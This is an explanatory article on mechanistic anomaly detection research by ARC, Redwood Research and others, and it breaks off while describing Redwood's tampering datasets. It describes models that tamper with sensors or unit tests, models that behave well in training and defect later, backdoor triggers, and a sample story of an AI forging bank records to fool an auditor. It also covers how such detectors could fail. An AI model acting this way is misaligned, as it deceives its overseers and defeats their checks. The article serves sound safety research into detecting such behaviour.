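# Theory-first and empirical-first research on mechanistic anomaly detection

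## Catching an AI system whose results look good for the wrong reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed AI safety technique for flagging inputs on which a model reaches its output by a different internal process than it uses on a set of trusted examples. It is meant for cases in which the output looks good to the people overseeing the model, but they would reject the way the model produced it if they understood it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposed the technique in 2022, and other groups have since built detectors and tried them on real models. Researchers disagree about whether to begin with a theory of what counts as a "different internal process" or with experiments on existing models.

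In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's work, Neyman (2023) recalled an OpenAI experiment in which researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard illustration is more elaborate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and actuators protect a diamond from thieves. An AI system operates the actuators because they are too complicated for people to control. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast video looks good, and another model learns to predict those judgements. A search procedure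 then tries many action sequences in the predictor and carries out the one whose forecast video gets the best predicted judgement.

The weakness is that the search ranks plans only by the forecast video. The video shows a diamond on its pedestal whether the plan stops the robber, ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or ends with a doctored camera, so the ranking cannot favor the plan that protects the diamond. More training on camera images does not help, because the predictor already forecasts correctly that the camera will show a diamond in all of these cases.

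The diamond's owners could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. The owners' position is also unstable if they must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Their alternative starts from the predictor's accuracy. To forecast what a doctored camera will show, the predictor must somewhere compute that the doctoring takes place, so the model contains this information even though it never appears on the screen. Getting a model to report information like this is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

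The obvious approach is to attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on simple episodes, where people know the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in episodes too complicated for people to follow. The trouble is that two quite different reporters would pass this training:

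- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack".
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the simple episodes, so they have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and the data don't favour the direct translator. If people label even a few training episodes wrongly, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes. The two give different answers only on the complicated episodes, where the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

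ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from late 2022, instead proposes starting with a set of trusted episodes in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was there, then testing whether it appears on camera for the same reason in each new episode. In the trusted episodes, the image stayed the same because the diamond was still there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video, the image also stays the same, but because the fake looks identical.

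### A model that defects once

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch both sensor tampering and a model that behaves well throughout training but then does something harmful in deployment, perhaps only once. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment or scheming when the model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later.

Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, discussed a simplified version of this problem in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). Suppose that a model checks the date before every decision and turns against its users from day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, the model passes every test, and more tests of the same kind would never expose it. But the date check inside the model returns the same result on every training example and a different result on day 50. A detector that has recorded the result as constant can raise an alarm when it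 changes, whatever the model does next. In favourable cases, the alarm comes while the model is still planning the harmful act.

Xu hopes that tampering and defection are more alike than researchers have tended to think, because in both cases the model selects its actions by a mechanism that it did not use in training. Filan doubted that the notion of a mechanism could support this argument. A definition broad enough to count a sensible response to an unprecedented event as the same mechanism used in training may also count defection as the same mechanism, if the model was always waiting for a chance to defect. Xu agreed that this was an "extremely valid objection".

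The proposal remains an aspiration for large models. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and wrote the 2022 post, says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that when a current model fails, nobody can look at its activations and tell that something has gone wrong.

### What a detector takes in and gives out

A detector works from a trusted set, a new input and the model's activations on both, and it returns a score.

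The trusted set consists of examples on which the overseers are confident that the good result is real. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers might obtain such a set. The paper studies measurement tampering, in which a model manipulates the sensors or tests that people use to judge it. For example, a coding model might force its unit tests to pass without doing the task. Developers could first train a model to imitate human demonstrations. At that stage people still understand what the model does and can rule out tampering, so its episodes can serve as the trusted set. The developers then train the model further by rewarding good measured results, which may make its behaviour hard to follow. Episodes from this later stage are untrusted because, although many may be sound, the overseers do not know which.

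Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A simple detector records them on the trusted set, calculates their average and spread, and scores a new input by how far its activations lie from that average. More ambitious designs are meant to capture how the model's parts work together. In either case, nobody has to describe tampering in advance. The overseers choose a threshold, and when an input scores above it, they investigate, discard the result or stop the system.

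ARC stated the task in general form. Let *f* be a function that combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. Let *D* be the trusted set and E[*f*] the average of *f* on it. Given a new input *x\**, the detector should determine how much of *f*(*x\**) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the ordinary variation of *f* on *D*, and how much from new reasons. This formula does not define "reasons", and ARC set out to define them through heuristic arguments, which are formal but non-rigorous explanations.

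The definition also covers cases where the output is correct. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that people can often check whether an answer is correct and still be unable to tell whether a normal or an anomalous mechanism produced it.

Xu compared ordinary anomaly detection to a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that are far from the average on two or more measurements. This works when faults affect something the factory can measure. A good forgery of a camera feed doesn't stand out in measurements like these, so MAD looks for unusual computation inside the model instead. It should flag an ordinary input if the model handles it in a new way, but it need not flag an unusual input that the model handles in the usual way. For example, a model that learned to add small numbers is working normally when it adds larger ones by the same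 procedure.

MAD also differs from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a network's computation into terms that people can read. A person with a full, readable account of the SmartVault predictor could check whether it forecasts a fake diamond. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes MAD's aim as extracting a signal that an episode is anomalous, without understanding every facet of the model's reasoning or assuming what triggers the bad behaviour. This makes the task more tractable, but overseers learn only that something differs and have to find out for themselves what it is. A clever new way of protecting the diamond might be flagged just as a theft would.

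### Scores and false alarms

Researchers usually measure a detector's quality by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Roger and colleagues calculate AUROC only on cases where every measurement looks good, so that the detector has to separate real successes from fakes. They note that AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

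In use, an overseer has to choose a threshold for flagging episodes, and when tampering is rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly sound episodes. Suppose a system tampers with the measurements in 10 of 10,000 episodes, and a detector catches 95% of tampering and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound episodes. The detector will catch 9 or 10 of the tampered episodes (0.95 × 10 = 9.5) and also flag about 100 sound ones (0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9), so fewer than one in eleven of the flagged episodes involves tampering.

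Whether this is good enough depends on what the overseers do with a flag. If a person can settle each case in an hour, they can find nearly all the tampering in 10,000 episodes with about 110 hours of work, which may be acceptable. If every flag triggers a shutdown, about 100 of the shutdowns will be false alarms. ARC suggested shutting down a flagged system and retraining it on the flagged case, but conceded that this may not be enough when even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or when nobody can judge the case.

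AUROC alone doesn't show how many tampered episodes a detector catches at a low false alarm rate. The detector in the example has an AUROC of at least 0.94 (0.95 × 0.99), regardless of how its remaining scores are distributed. Another detector could have an AUROC of 0.94 by ranking 6% of sound episodes above every tampered one and the other 94% below. That detector would raise about 600 false alarms before its first catch, and at a false alarm rate of 1% it would catch no tampered episodes.

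A larger trusted set can reduce false alarms if new inputs come from the same source as the trusted examples. Xu argues that, with a million clean examples, a detector can flag every mechanism absent from them and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs, because anything much more common would already have appeared. A model that defects once in a billion cases would have shown no defection in the clean set, so its first defection would stand out. However, new inputs can easily differ from the trusted examples. For example, if those examples all date from before 2024, the year takes a new value on 1 January 2024.

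### Theory first or experiments first

Three organisations recur in this research. Christiano describes ARC as developing "methods for white-box analysis of neural networks", which use a network's internals as well as its outputs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built datasets for detecting measurement tampering. EleutherAI, a research group best known for openly released language models, tested a wide range of detectors on models it had trained to make errors. A separate team, ARC Evals, did the evaluations of commercial models that many readers will know ARC for. In December 2023 that team announced that it was leaving ARC to become a standalone nonprofit called METR.

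Theory-first research seeks definitions and algorithms with provable or worst-case properties before anyone builds a detector. ARC's method in the ELK report was a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a coherent and possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Christiano and colleagues justify this strict test by arguing that nobody knows what future systems will look like, and that a method that happens to work on current ones may stop working. However, a theorist can spend years on definitions without producing a detector.

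Empirical-first research builds datasets and detectors for existing models and learns from the results. Erik Jenner and collaborators presented this approach in 2024 as a complement to ARC's. They proposed to create harder benchmarks and better methods step by step rather than search for a principled definition of "reasons". This approach produces results sooner, but they cover only the models and kinds of tampering that the researchers thought to include.

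The labels describe where a group starts, and the two approaches overlap. ARC's 2022 post listed experiments that its author wanted others to run. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) includes ARC's own experimental study on small language models among ARC's main results. ARC's blog had introduced that study as its "first empirical paper". The experimenters took their problem from ARC. Redwood Research modelled one of its datasets on the diamond in the vault, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the ELK problem, and Johnston and colleagues cite Christiano's 2022 post for the idea of MAD.

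## 2022: ARC proposes to detect anomalies by explaining a model's behaviour

The detector in ARC's 2022 post needs an explanation of why outputs look good on the trusted set, so that it can test whether a given output looks good for the usual reason. Christiano did not yet have a definition of "explanation" that a computer could apply. He and two ARC colleagues set out to find one in a mathematical paper they published around the same time.

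### From a regularity to an alarm

The procedure begins with a regularity in the model's output on the trusted set. In the SmartVault, the predictor often forecasts that the diamond will stay on its pedestal. Millions of predicted pixels form a diamond, which several cameras show from consistent angles and which barely changes between frames. Random pixels would almost never produce this pattern, so something in the predictor must explain it.

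The developers then look for an explanation of the regularity. ARC wants one in terms of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs, because the weights determine the behaviour however they came about. It would therefore not be enough to say that training rewarded the predictor for matching reality, where diamonds stay where they are. The explanation will differ between predictors. One predictor might model objects as basic things that persist by default. Another might simulate light reflecting from atoms, so that the diamond's persistence follows from a great deal of simulated physics.

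A companion post, the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, illustrates this search with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Suppose that two distant sensors each fire on 0.1% of time steps. If they were unrelated, the second would fire at a particular delay after the first on only 0.0001% of steps (0.001 × 0.001). If this happens a hundred times as often, there must be a reason, which is that gliders pass over one sensor and then the other. Someone who didn't know about gliders could discover them by asking why the sensors are correlated.

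The last step is to test the explanation on a new input and raise an alarm if it does not apply. For example, two separate gliders might hit the two sensors at just the right moments, which would give the usual reading for a different reason. Christiano thinks the same test would catch even a thief who left an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond. The diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because its atoms stay in place under small disturbances, but the theft is an enormous disturbance engineered to leave the same arrangement behind.

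### Why the detector considers many explanations

A large network may have a thousand heuristics that all contribute to its forecast of a stable diamond, so the explanation will have many parts. Even if the trusted set contains no tampering, the predictor may assign tampering a small probability in the same circumstances, and a complete explanation of its forecasts would then include tampering among the causes. A detector that checked new inputs against the complete explanation would let tampering through. The developers cannot delete the parts that involve tampering, because they do not know which ones they are.

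They may still be able to say that the bad parts are rare. Christiano's rule sets a small number ε above the total probability of all bad causes on the trusted set. A selection of parts is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the regularity, because it might then be the complete list of legitimate causes. The detector raises an alarm on a new input if at least one plausibly good selection leaves the result unexplained.

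Suppose the diamond appears safe on the trusted set for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (95% of the effect), a locked door stops a thief (4.95%), or the camera is faulty (0.05%). With ε at 0.1%, a selection of these reasons has to cover at least 99.9% of the effect. It can leave out the camera fault, because the other two reasons cover 99.95%, but it cannot leave out the locked door. A new episode in which the door stops a thief therefore passes, since every permitted selection explains it. An episode in which the diamond appears safe only because of a camera fault raises an alarm, since the permitted selection that leaves out the camera fault does not explain it.

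This rule depends on breaking an explanation into parts, like the terms of a sum. If the detector could choose individual cases instead, the rule would no longer separate good cases from bad ones. The rule can also raise false alarms on rare but legitimate causes. Christiano gives the example of a forecast that depends on a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, with ε at one in a billion. The detector could then drop any one of them, and would flag a case that relied on it just as it would flag tampering.

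A more serious difficulty is that the detector may flag a clever new defence if the trusted set contains no attempted robberies. Christiano tentatively suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. The detector would accept any reason for the diamond being safe, as long as the two sensors agree for the usual reason, which is that a diamond is there.

Mark Xu explained this idea to Filan with a row of five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the pressure plate register one. Tampering costs $2 and the wall costs $3, so a search for the cheapest plan will choose tampering. Both sensors report a diamond in either case. With the wall, they agree because the diamond is there, and the detector must keep this link in its explanation because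 it accounts for nearly all the agreement on the trusted set. With tampering, each sensor's reading has a separate cause. Two such faults almost never coincided on the trusted set, so the detector can leave their coincidence out of its explanation, which then doesn't account for the sensors' agreement.

Whether this works depends on details of explanations that ARC had not settled, and Christiano wrote that ARC had mostly postponed work on it.

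### The steps that could fail

The plan needed a formal definition of an explanation, a way to use explanations to judge new cases, and a method for finding explanations. In late 2022 ARC was devoting about a third of its research to each of the first two problems. Christiano expected significant progress on both within six months.

He was much less confident about finding explanations. He wrote that there was "a good chance that it won't be possible", under this plan or any other, and called this the main technical risk. He took some comfort in the possibility that the search would fail only where every approach to ELK would also fail.

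Xu saw the risk slightly differently in 2023. He thought the hardest task was to define explanations so that they could be found. An ordinary mathematical proof would satisfy a loose definition, but nobody can expect to find short proofs about a large network's behaviour. He described the first quarter of 2023 as "a bit rough" and ARC's progress over the first half of the year as about as expected.

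### What a heuristic estimator does

The mathematical paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), starts from the way mathematicians guess at answers they cannot prove. If they know the averages of *X* and *Y* but nothing about how the two are related, they estimate the average of *XY* by multiplying the two averages. They revise the estimate if somebody points out a connection. The paper calls this the presumption of independence and credits the mathematician Terence Tao with having already stated it in essentially this form.

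A heuristic estimator is a proposed program that would do this systematically. It takes a formal expression for some quantity *X* and a set of heuristic arguments, and returns its best estimate of *X*. With no arguments, it returns a default estimate. A heuristic argument might be that two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

A proof checker also takes in a statement and an argument, but it outputs "don't know" until it receives a complete proof that the statement is true or false, after which its answer is final. A heuristic estimator always gives an estimate, has to combine conflicting arguments, and may revise that estimate when it receives another argument.

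This makes it useful where proof is infeasible. SHA-256, for example, is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to prove whether some 256-bit input produces all zeros. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, so the chance that at least one works is about 63% (1 − 1/e).

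Christiano and his co-authors ask for six properties. Below, Ẽ(*X*) is the estimate of *X* in light of all the arguments so far.

- The estimate of a constant is the constant itself.
- Estimates add up: Ẽ(*aX* + *bY*) = *a*Ẽ(*X*) + *b*Ẽ(*Y*) for any constants *a* and *b*.
- Proofs count. If somebody can prove that *X* is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps Ẽ(*X*) at or above zero, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
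- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- The order of the arguments makes no difference, and neither does repeating them.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related, then Ẽ(*XY*) = Ẽ(*X*)Ẽ(*Y*).

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". The requirements still rule out some natural ideas, such as an estimator that returns the midpoint between the best upper and lower bounds that anyone can prove. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to prove anything about. The estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2. These probabilities sum to 2, but they should sum to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

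When it published the paper, ARC knew of no estimator with all six properties. ARC's later paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### Twin primes below one million

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many such pairs but have not proved it. Christiano and colleagues use twin primes as their first example of a heuristic argument.

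A number near *t* is prime with probability of about 1/ln *t*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether *n* is prime is independent of whether *n* + 2 is prime, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln *t*)². The paper calculates this chance at *t* = one million and multiplies it by one million, which gives about 5,240 pairs below one million. That is too low even if the two events are independent, because primes are more common among smaller numbers. Adding up the chance across the whole range gives about 6,250.

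But the two events are related. If *n* is odd, *n* + 2 is odd as well. Under independence, both numbers would be odd a quarter of the time, but they are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Under independence, the probability that neither number is divisible by 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But this happens only when *n* leaves a remainder of 2, since a remainder of 0 makes *n* divisible by 3 and a remainder of 1 makes *n* + 2 divisible by 3. The true probability is 1/3, which is three quarters of 4/9. Each larger prime requires a smaller correction of the same kind.

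| Divisors taken into account | Latest correction | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 6,247 |
| 2 | × 2 | 12,494 |
| 2 and 3 | × 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | × 15/16 | 8,785 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | × 35/36 | 8,541 |
| All primes | × 1.3203 in total | 8,248 |

The actual number of pairs is 8,169, so the first estimate is 24% too low and the last is 1% too high. Improving the estimate did not require counting any pairs.

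This is a simple example of what ARC wants from an explanation. For the SmartVault, the quantity *X* could be the share of trusted episodes in which the predictor forecasts a visible diamond. An estimator that treated every pixel as independent would put this share at almost zero. Arguments about how the predictor represents objects and light would raise the estimate towards the share the developers observe, just as arguments about divisors raise the estimate for twin primes. The explanation is the set of arguments that brings the estimate up to the observed share, and the detector can then check which of them a new input relies on. Xu described a heuristic argument as roughly a list of mechanisms and how they relate to each other.

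The table also shows that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. The argument about division by 2 is correct, but on its own it moves the estimate from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. According to the paper, no estimator is likely to avoid this. Someone could therefore mislead an estimator by presenting only the arguments that push the estimate in one direction. Xu suggests giving the estimator everything that the search for arguments looked at, including what it discarded. If the estimator receives every value in the order the search found it, the searcher cannot know in advance which ones will push the estimate up.

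Sometimes one new argument overturns the estimate completely. The same starting method predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by one, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A subtler example is the equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. Treating possible solutions as independent implies that the equation certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. Mathematicians found that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so the possible solutions are not independent. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" therefore says that an estimator's probabilities measure only the uncertainty from chance and do not include the possibility that somebody will notice a new connection.

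ARC's researchers took a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition of a heuristic argument they could not guard against their own bias. They also conjectured that mathematical regularities never hold by sheer coincidence, so that there is always some heuristic argument to find. The plan for anomaly detection needs something similar to be true of neural networks.

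### Carrying means and covariances through a circuit

The paper proposes logical circuits as an intermediate case between prime numbers and neural networks. A circuit takes in a string of zeros and ones and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them is. The task is to estimate how often the circuit's final output is 1 when the inputs are random.

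The simplest method works through the circuit from the inputs, treating the two inputs of each gate as independent. In the paper's example, two AND gates feed a final XOR gate, and each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If they were independent, exactly one of them would output 1 with probability (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because the AND gates share an input and so tend to give the same output.

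A better method also tracks this connection. The covariance of two quantities measures how much they vary together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The AND gates both output 1 a quarter of the time. If they were independent, this would happen 9/64 of the time, so their covariance is 16/64 − 9/64 = 7/64. If the estimator is given an argument that includes this covariance, it can add 7/64 to 9/64 and get the correct figure of a quarter. It then correctly calculates the probability that exactly one gate outputs 1 as 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4.

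Xu described the same procedure for neural networks. An estimator can carry the average of each quantity through the network, multiplying averages wherever the network multiplies quantities. This may work well for a network with random weights, which has no systematic correlations, but it fails in simple ways on other networks. If a quantity averages zero and the network squares it, the method estimates the average square as 0 × 0 = 0, although squares are never negative and usually positive. Tracking the quantity's variance, which is its covariance with itself, corrects the estimate.

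Connections can also involve three or more quantities. The paper handles these with cumulants, which extend averages and covariances to larger groups. Its method, cumulant propagation, takes advice about which connections to track as input, but it often returns impossible answers for circuits, such as a probability below 0 or above 1. By mid-2023 ARC had a variant that Xu said was more accurate on most of the circuits they had tried.

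Running the circuit on random inputs and counting how often it outputs 1 would be much easier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agrees that a thousand samples would often be more convincing than any heuristic argument. However, sampling cannot measure very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while a heuristic argument can sometimes do it by examining how the circuit is built. Sampling also does not show why the circuit behaves as it does, and it gives the same answer even when somebody has scrambled the circuit beyond understanding. Anomaly detection requires that explanation, because the detector has to determine whether a new output has the same cause. ARC has since made outperforming random sampling the focus of its work on neural networks.

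Checking every possible input would be a valid proof of the behaviour but a useless explanation of it. If a circuit with *n* inputs always outputs 1, this proof has 2ⁿ steps, and each seems to come out right by coincidence. ARC suggests that a good explanation has to be short and make the behaviour unsurprising. Its rough score for an explanation is the logarithm of the probability that the estimator assigns to the behaviour given the explanation, minus the explanation's length.

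### Can explanations be found efficiently?

Two follow-up posts from late 2022 discuss whether the plan is computationally feasible. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano argues that a formal definition of an explanation would make finding explanations a well-posed search problem. A computer could score any candidate explanation, and developers could then look for good ones with the same kind of automated search that trains neural networks.

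His simplest hope was that an explanation would need no more numbers than the model it explains. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. An explanation of that size would be far too long for a person to read, but a computer could build it during training, adjusting the explanation a little each time it adjusts the model.

Christiano then gave a counterexample to this hope. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, yet some correlation on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules. But a pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it appears reasonably often when the grid starts from random cells. A search that uses as much computing power as the simulation should therefore find the pattern. This led him to a weaker conjecture, that finding an explanation takes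 no more computing power than finding and running the model. He considered this plausible but had no proof.

He also argued that the goal is modest by the standards of interpretability research, because people don't need to understand the explanations. Suppose researchers find a neuron that is active when a model predicts that a person is standing in front of the camera. That neuron would distinguish a real person from a doctored image, and finding it would provide most of what is needed to explain why the model predicts human faces. If explanations of this kind can't be found, much of interpretability is probably in trouble too.

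### Can different mechanisms be told apart efficiently?

The second question is whether there is always an efficient way to tell which of two mechanisms produced a result. Christiano's hardest example, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is the Fermat test, an old test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, you raise a random smaller number *a* to the power *n* and divide the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes and most other numbers fail, but a few non-primes, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*.

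The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat primality test because subtracting one from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a simpler reason, which is that its only prime factor is itself. Two distinct mechanisms therefore lead to the same test result, and the result doesn't show which one produced it.

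In Christiano's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to a camera showing happy people. Primes correspond to people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. If an AI system searches for numbers that pass the test and meet a further condition that is rare among primes, it may well find a Carmichael number.

Better tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which examines intermediate steps in the calculation. For 561 with *a* = 2, one step leaves a remainder of 67, and squaring 67 leaves a remainder of 1. If *n* is prime, only the remainders 1 and *n* − 1 leave 1 when squared, so 561 cannot be prime. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they had a test like this, and Christiano knew of no automatic way to derive the better test from the weaker one. Similarly, a neural network might learn to predict what the cameras show even though developers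 have no way to learn a test for tampering.

He could not find an example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. He did not treat this as strong evidence, since "distinct mechanism" has no precise definition and a claim about every possible circuit is very ambitious. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

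If the claim is false, other approaches would fail along with MAD. Training a reporter to answer honestly would fail even if people could label every example correctly, because training could not find a reporter that recognises tampering. Interpretability would fail in the same cases for the same reason. Christiano therefore wanted to settle whether the claim is true before asking whether explanations can be found. He expected that an argument for why mechanisms can be told apart would probably also show that explanations can be found. The fallback would be better-protected sensors, though he was reluctant to depend on them.

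### Why ARC began with theory

The builder-and-breaker game from the ELK report lets a small group of researchers consider and reject many ideas without building them. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this approach may overlook methods that work because of some helpful structure in real neural networks.

Xu gave Filan another reason, which was that progress was hard to measure. On the tasks available in 2023, developers could often tell mechanisms apart by retraining or fine-tuning the model, or with other simple techniques. Xu did not expect these techniques to work in more complicated settings, but they already did so well on the available tasks that it would be hard to show a new method was better. Researchers would also learn little from a good score about whether the method would work on the systems ARC was worried about. This is a fair point about weak benchmarks, but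 it can also be a reason to build harder ones.

Xu also wanted a definition of explanation that applies to any computation, not only neural networks. Redwood Research had developed causal scrubbing, which tests a proposed explanation of a network by replacing internal values that should not matter if the explanation is right. Christiano thought this might also serve as the definition his plan needed. Xu preferred arguments with no experimental component, closer in form to proofs, and said that approaches like causal scrubbing often measure some things and deduce the rest.

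The hope of finding what Christiano calls a decisive solution motivated these choices. Researchers would state some robust assumptions about machine learning, prove that their method has certain properties under those assumptions, and argue convincingly that those properties remove the reasons to fear that AI systems will deliberately disempower humanity. He thought that if such a solution were clearly impossible, ARC should change how it works and would have a strong reason to move towards experiments. He expected most of ARC's impact to come from more modest results, such as a precise goal for interpretability research or algorithms that work in practice but not in the worst case.

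Xu, an ARC researcher, estimated a one in seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years, and said the most likely single outcome was "we just get nothing".

In one experiment that Christiano wanted other groups to run, developers train a model to behave normally on clean data and to output large numbers whenever a hidden trigger, or backdoor, is present. The detector has the clean data and must recognise inputs that set off the backdoor. Christiano suggested making this harder by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor. Another experiment recreates the vault as a grid with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras and rocks that a robot can push. The aim of a third is to determine whether a character in a story gives a wrong answer because the language model does not know the right one, or because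 the model has worked out that the character would not know it.

He considered these better targets for experiments than ELK, because hard anomaly detection problems already arise in existing models and hard versions of ELK do not yet. When Filan asked in 2023 about promising experimental work, Xu could name only one project, a set of benchmarks that Redwood Research was building.

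## 2023: Redwood Research builds a benchmark for tampered measurements

In August 2023, Redwood Research published the benchmarks that Xu had mentioned. They consist of four text datasets in which every measurement can look good even though the outcome is bad. Redwood used them to compare seven ways of telling real successes from fake ones. Roger and colleagues present these comparisons as the first experiments to exploit the structure that ARC had pointed to in its theoretical work. Christiano helped devise two of the detection techniques.

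### Real and fake positives

Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a yes-or-no outcome. The text usually describes a series of actions, and each measurement is an imperfect check on whether the actions achieved a good outcome. When all the measurements are positive, Redwood calls the example a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is bad.

The trusted set includes successes and failures but no tampering, so the measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted set is larger and harder. It contains real positives, positives produced by tampering, examples with only negative measurements, and examples whose measurements disagree with each other. Detector builders can use the texts, the measurements and which set each example came from. Redwood held back the true outcomes in the untrusted set and used them mainly for scoring.

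Unlike ARC's proposed detector, Redwood's detectors can also learn from a large dataset that includes unlabeled tampering. Redwood mainly wanted to stop training from systematically rewarding tampering, so developers could tolerate some of it at first, as long as the detector eventually learned from it.

In these experiments, Redwood built the tampering into the examples rather than having a model do it. Redwood trained a model to predict the measurements from the text, and the detectors work with this predictor, much as ARC's detectors would work with the predictor in the SmartVault.

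### Four datasets

The first dataset turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. Each program begins with a list, the vault, that contains a `Diamond` object. Code for a protector and then for a robber changes the list and other parts of the program. Three commands then check whether the shiniest object in the vault has a shine of 5, whether the hardest has a hardness of 5, and whether a printout of the vault contains the word "Diamond". The outcome is good if a `Diamond` object is still in the list. In Roger and colleagues' example of a fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but all three checks succeed because the protector has added a rock as hard as a diamond, made the shine check always return 5, and replaced the printout with one that lists a diamond.

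Redwood wrote 29 easy templates for such actions and 76 hard ones. The easy templates never produce positive measurements without a diamond, so the trusted programs use only the easy ones. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted programs are fake positives. Redwood made eight versions of the dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the hard actions.

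For the second dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. Each story ends once the system has described its plan. GPT-4 then predicted whether the money would really be in the account and what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and checking the transactions. In one fake positive, a system called Quantum has two months to earn $5 billion. Instead of earning the money, it plans to copy the bank's website, send the auditor an email that makes the copy seem genuine, forge transaction records, and prepare synthetic voices in case the auditor phones the invented customers.

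Redwood made the stories harder to classify by having GPT-4 write all the trusted ones in very simple English. In many untrusted stories, the system makes real money by hacking, identity theft or forgery, so a detector that only looked for criminal-sounding plans would wrongly flag stories in which the money is real.

Roger and colleagues call the third dataset, text properties, "very artificial and convoluted". Each example is a passage with instructions for rewriting it. The instructions list several conditions, each with one or more changes to make if the passage meets it. The changes for the last condition are always to include expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The outcome is whether the passage meets the last condition. The measurements are GPT-4's answers to whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film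 reference.

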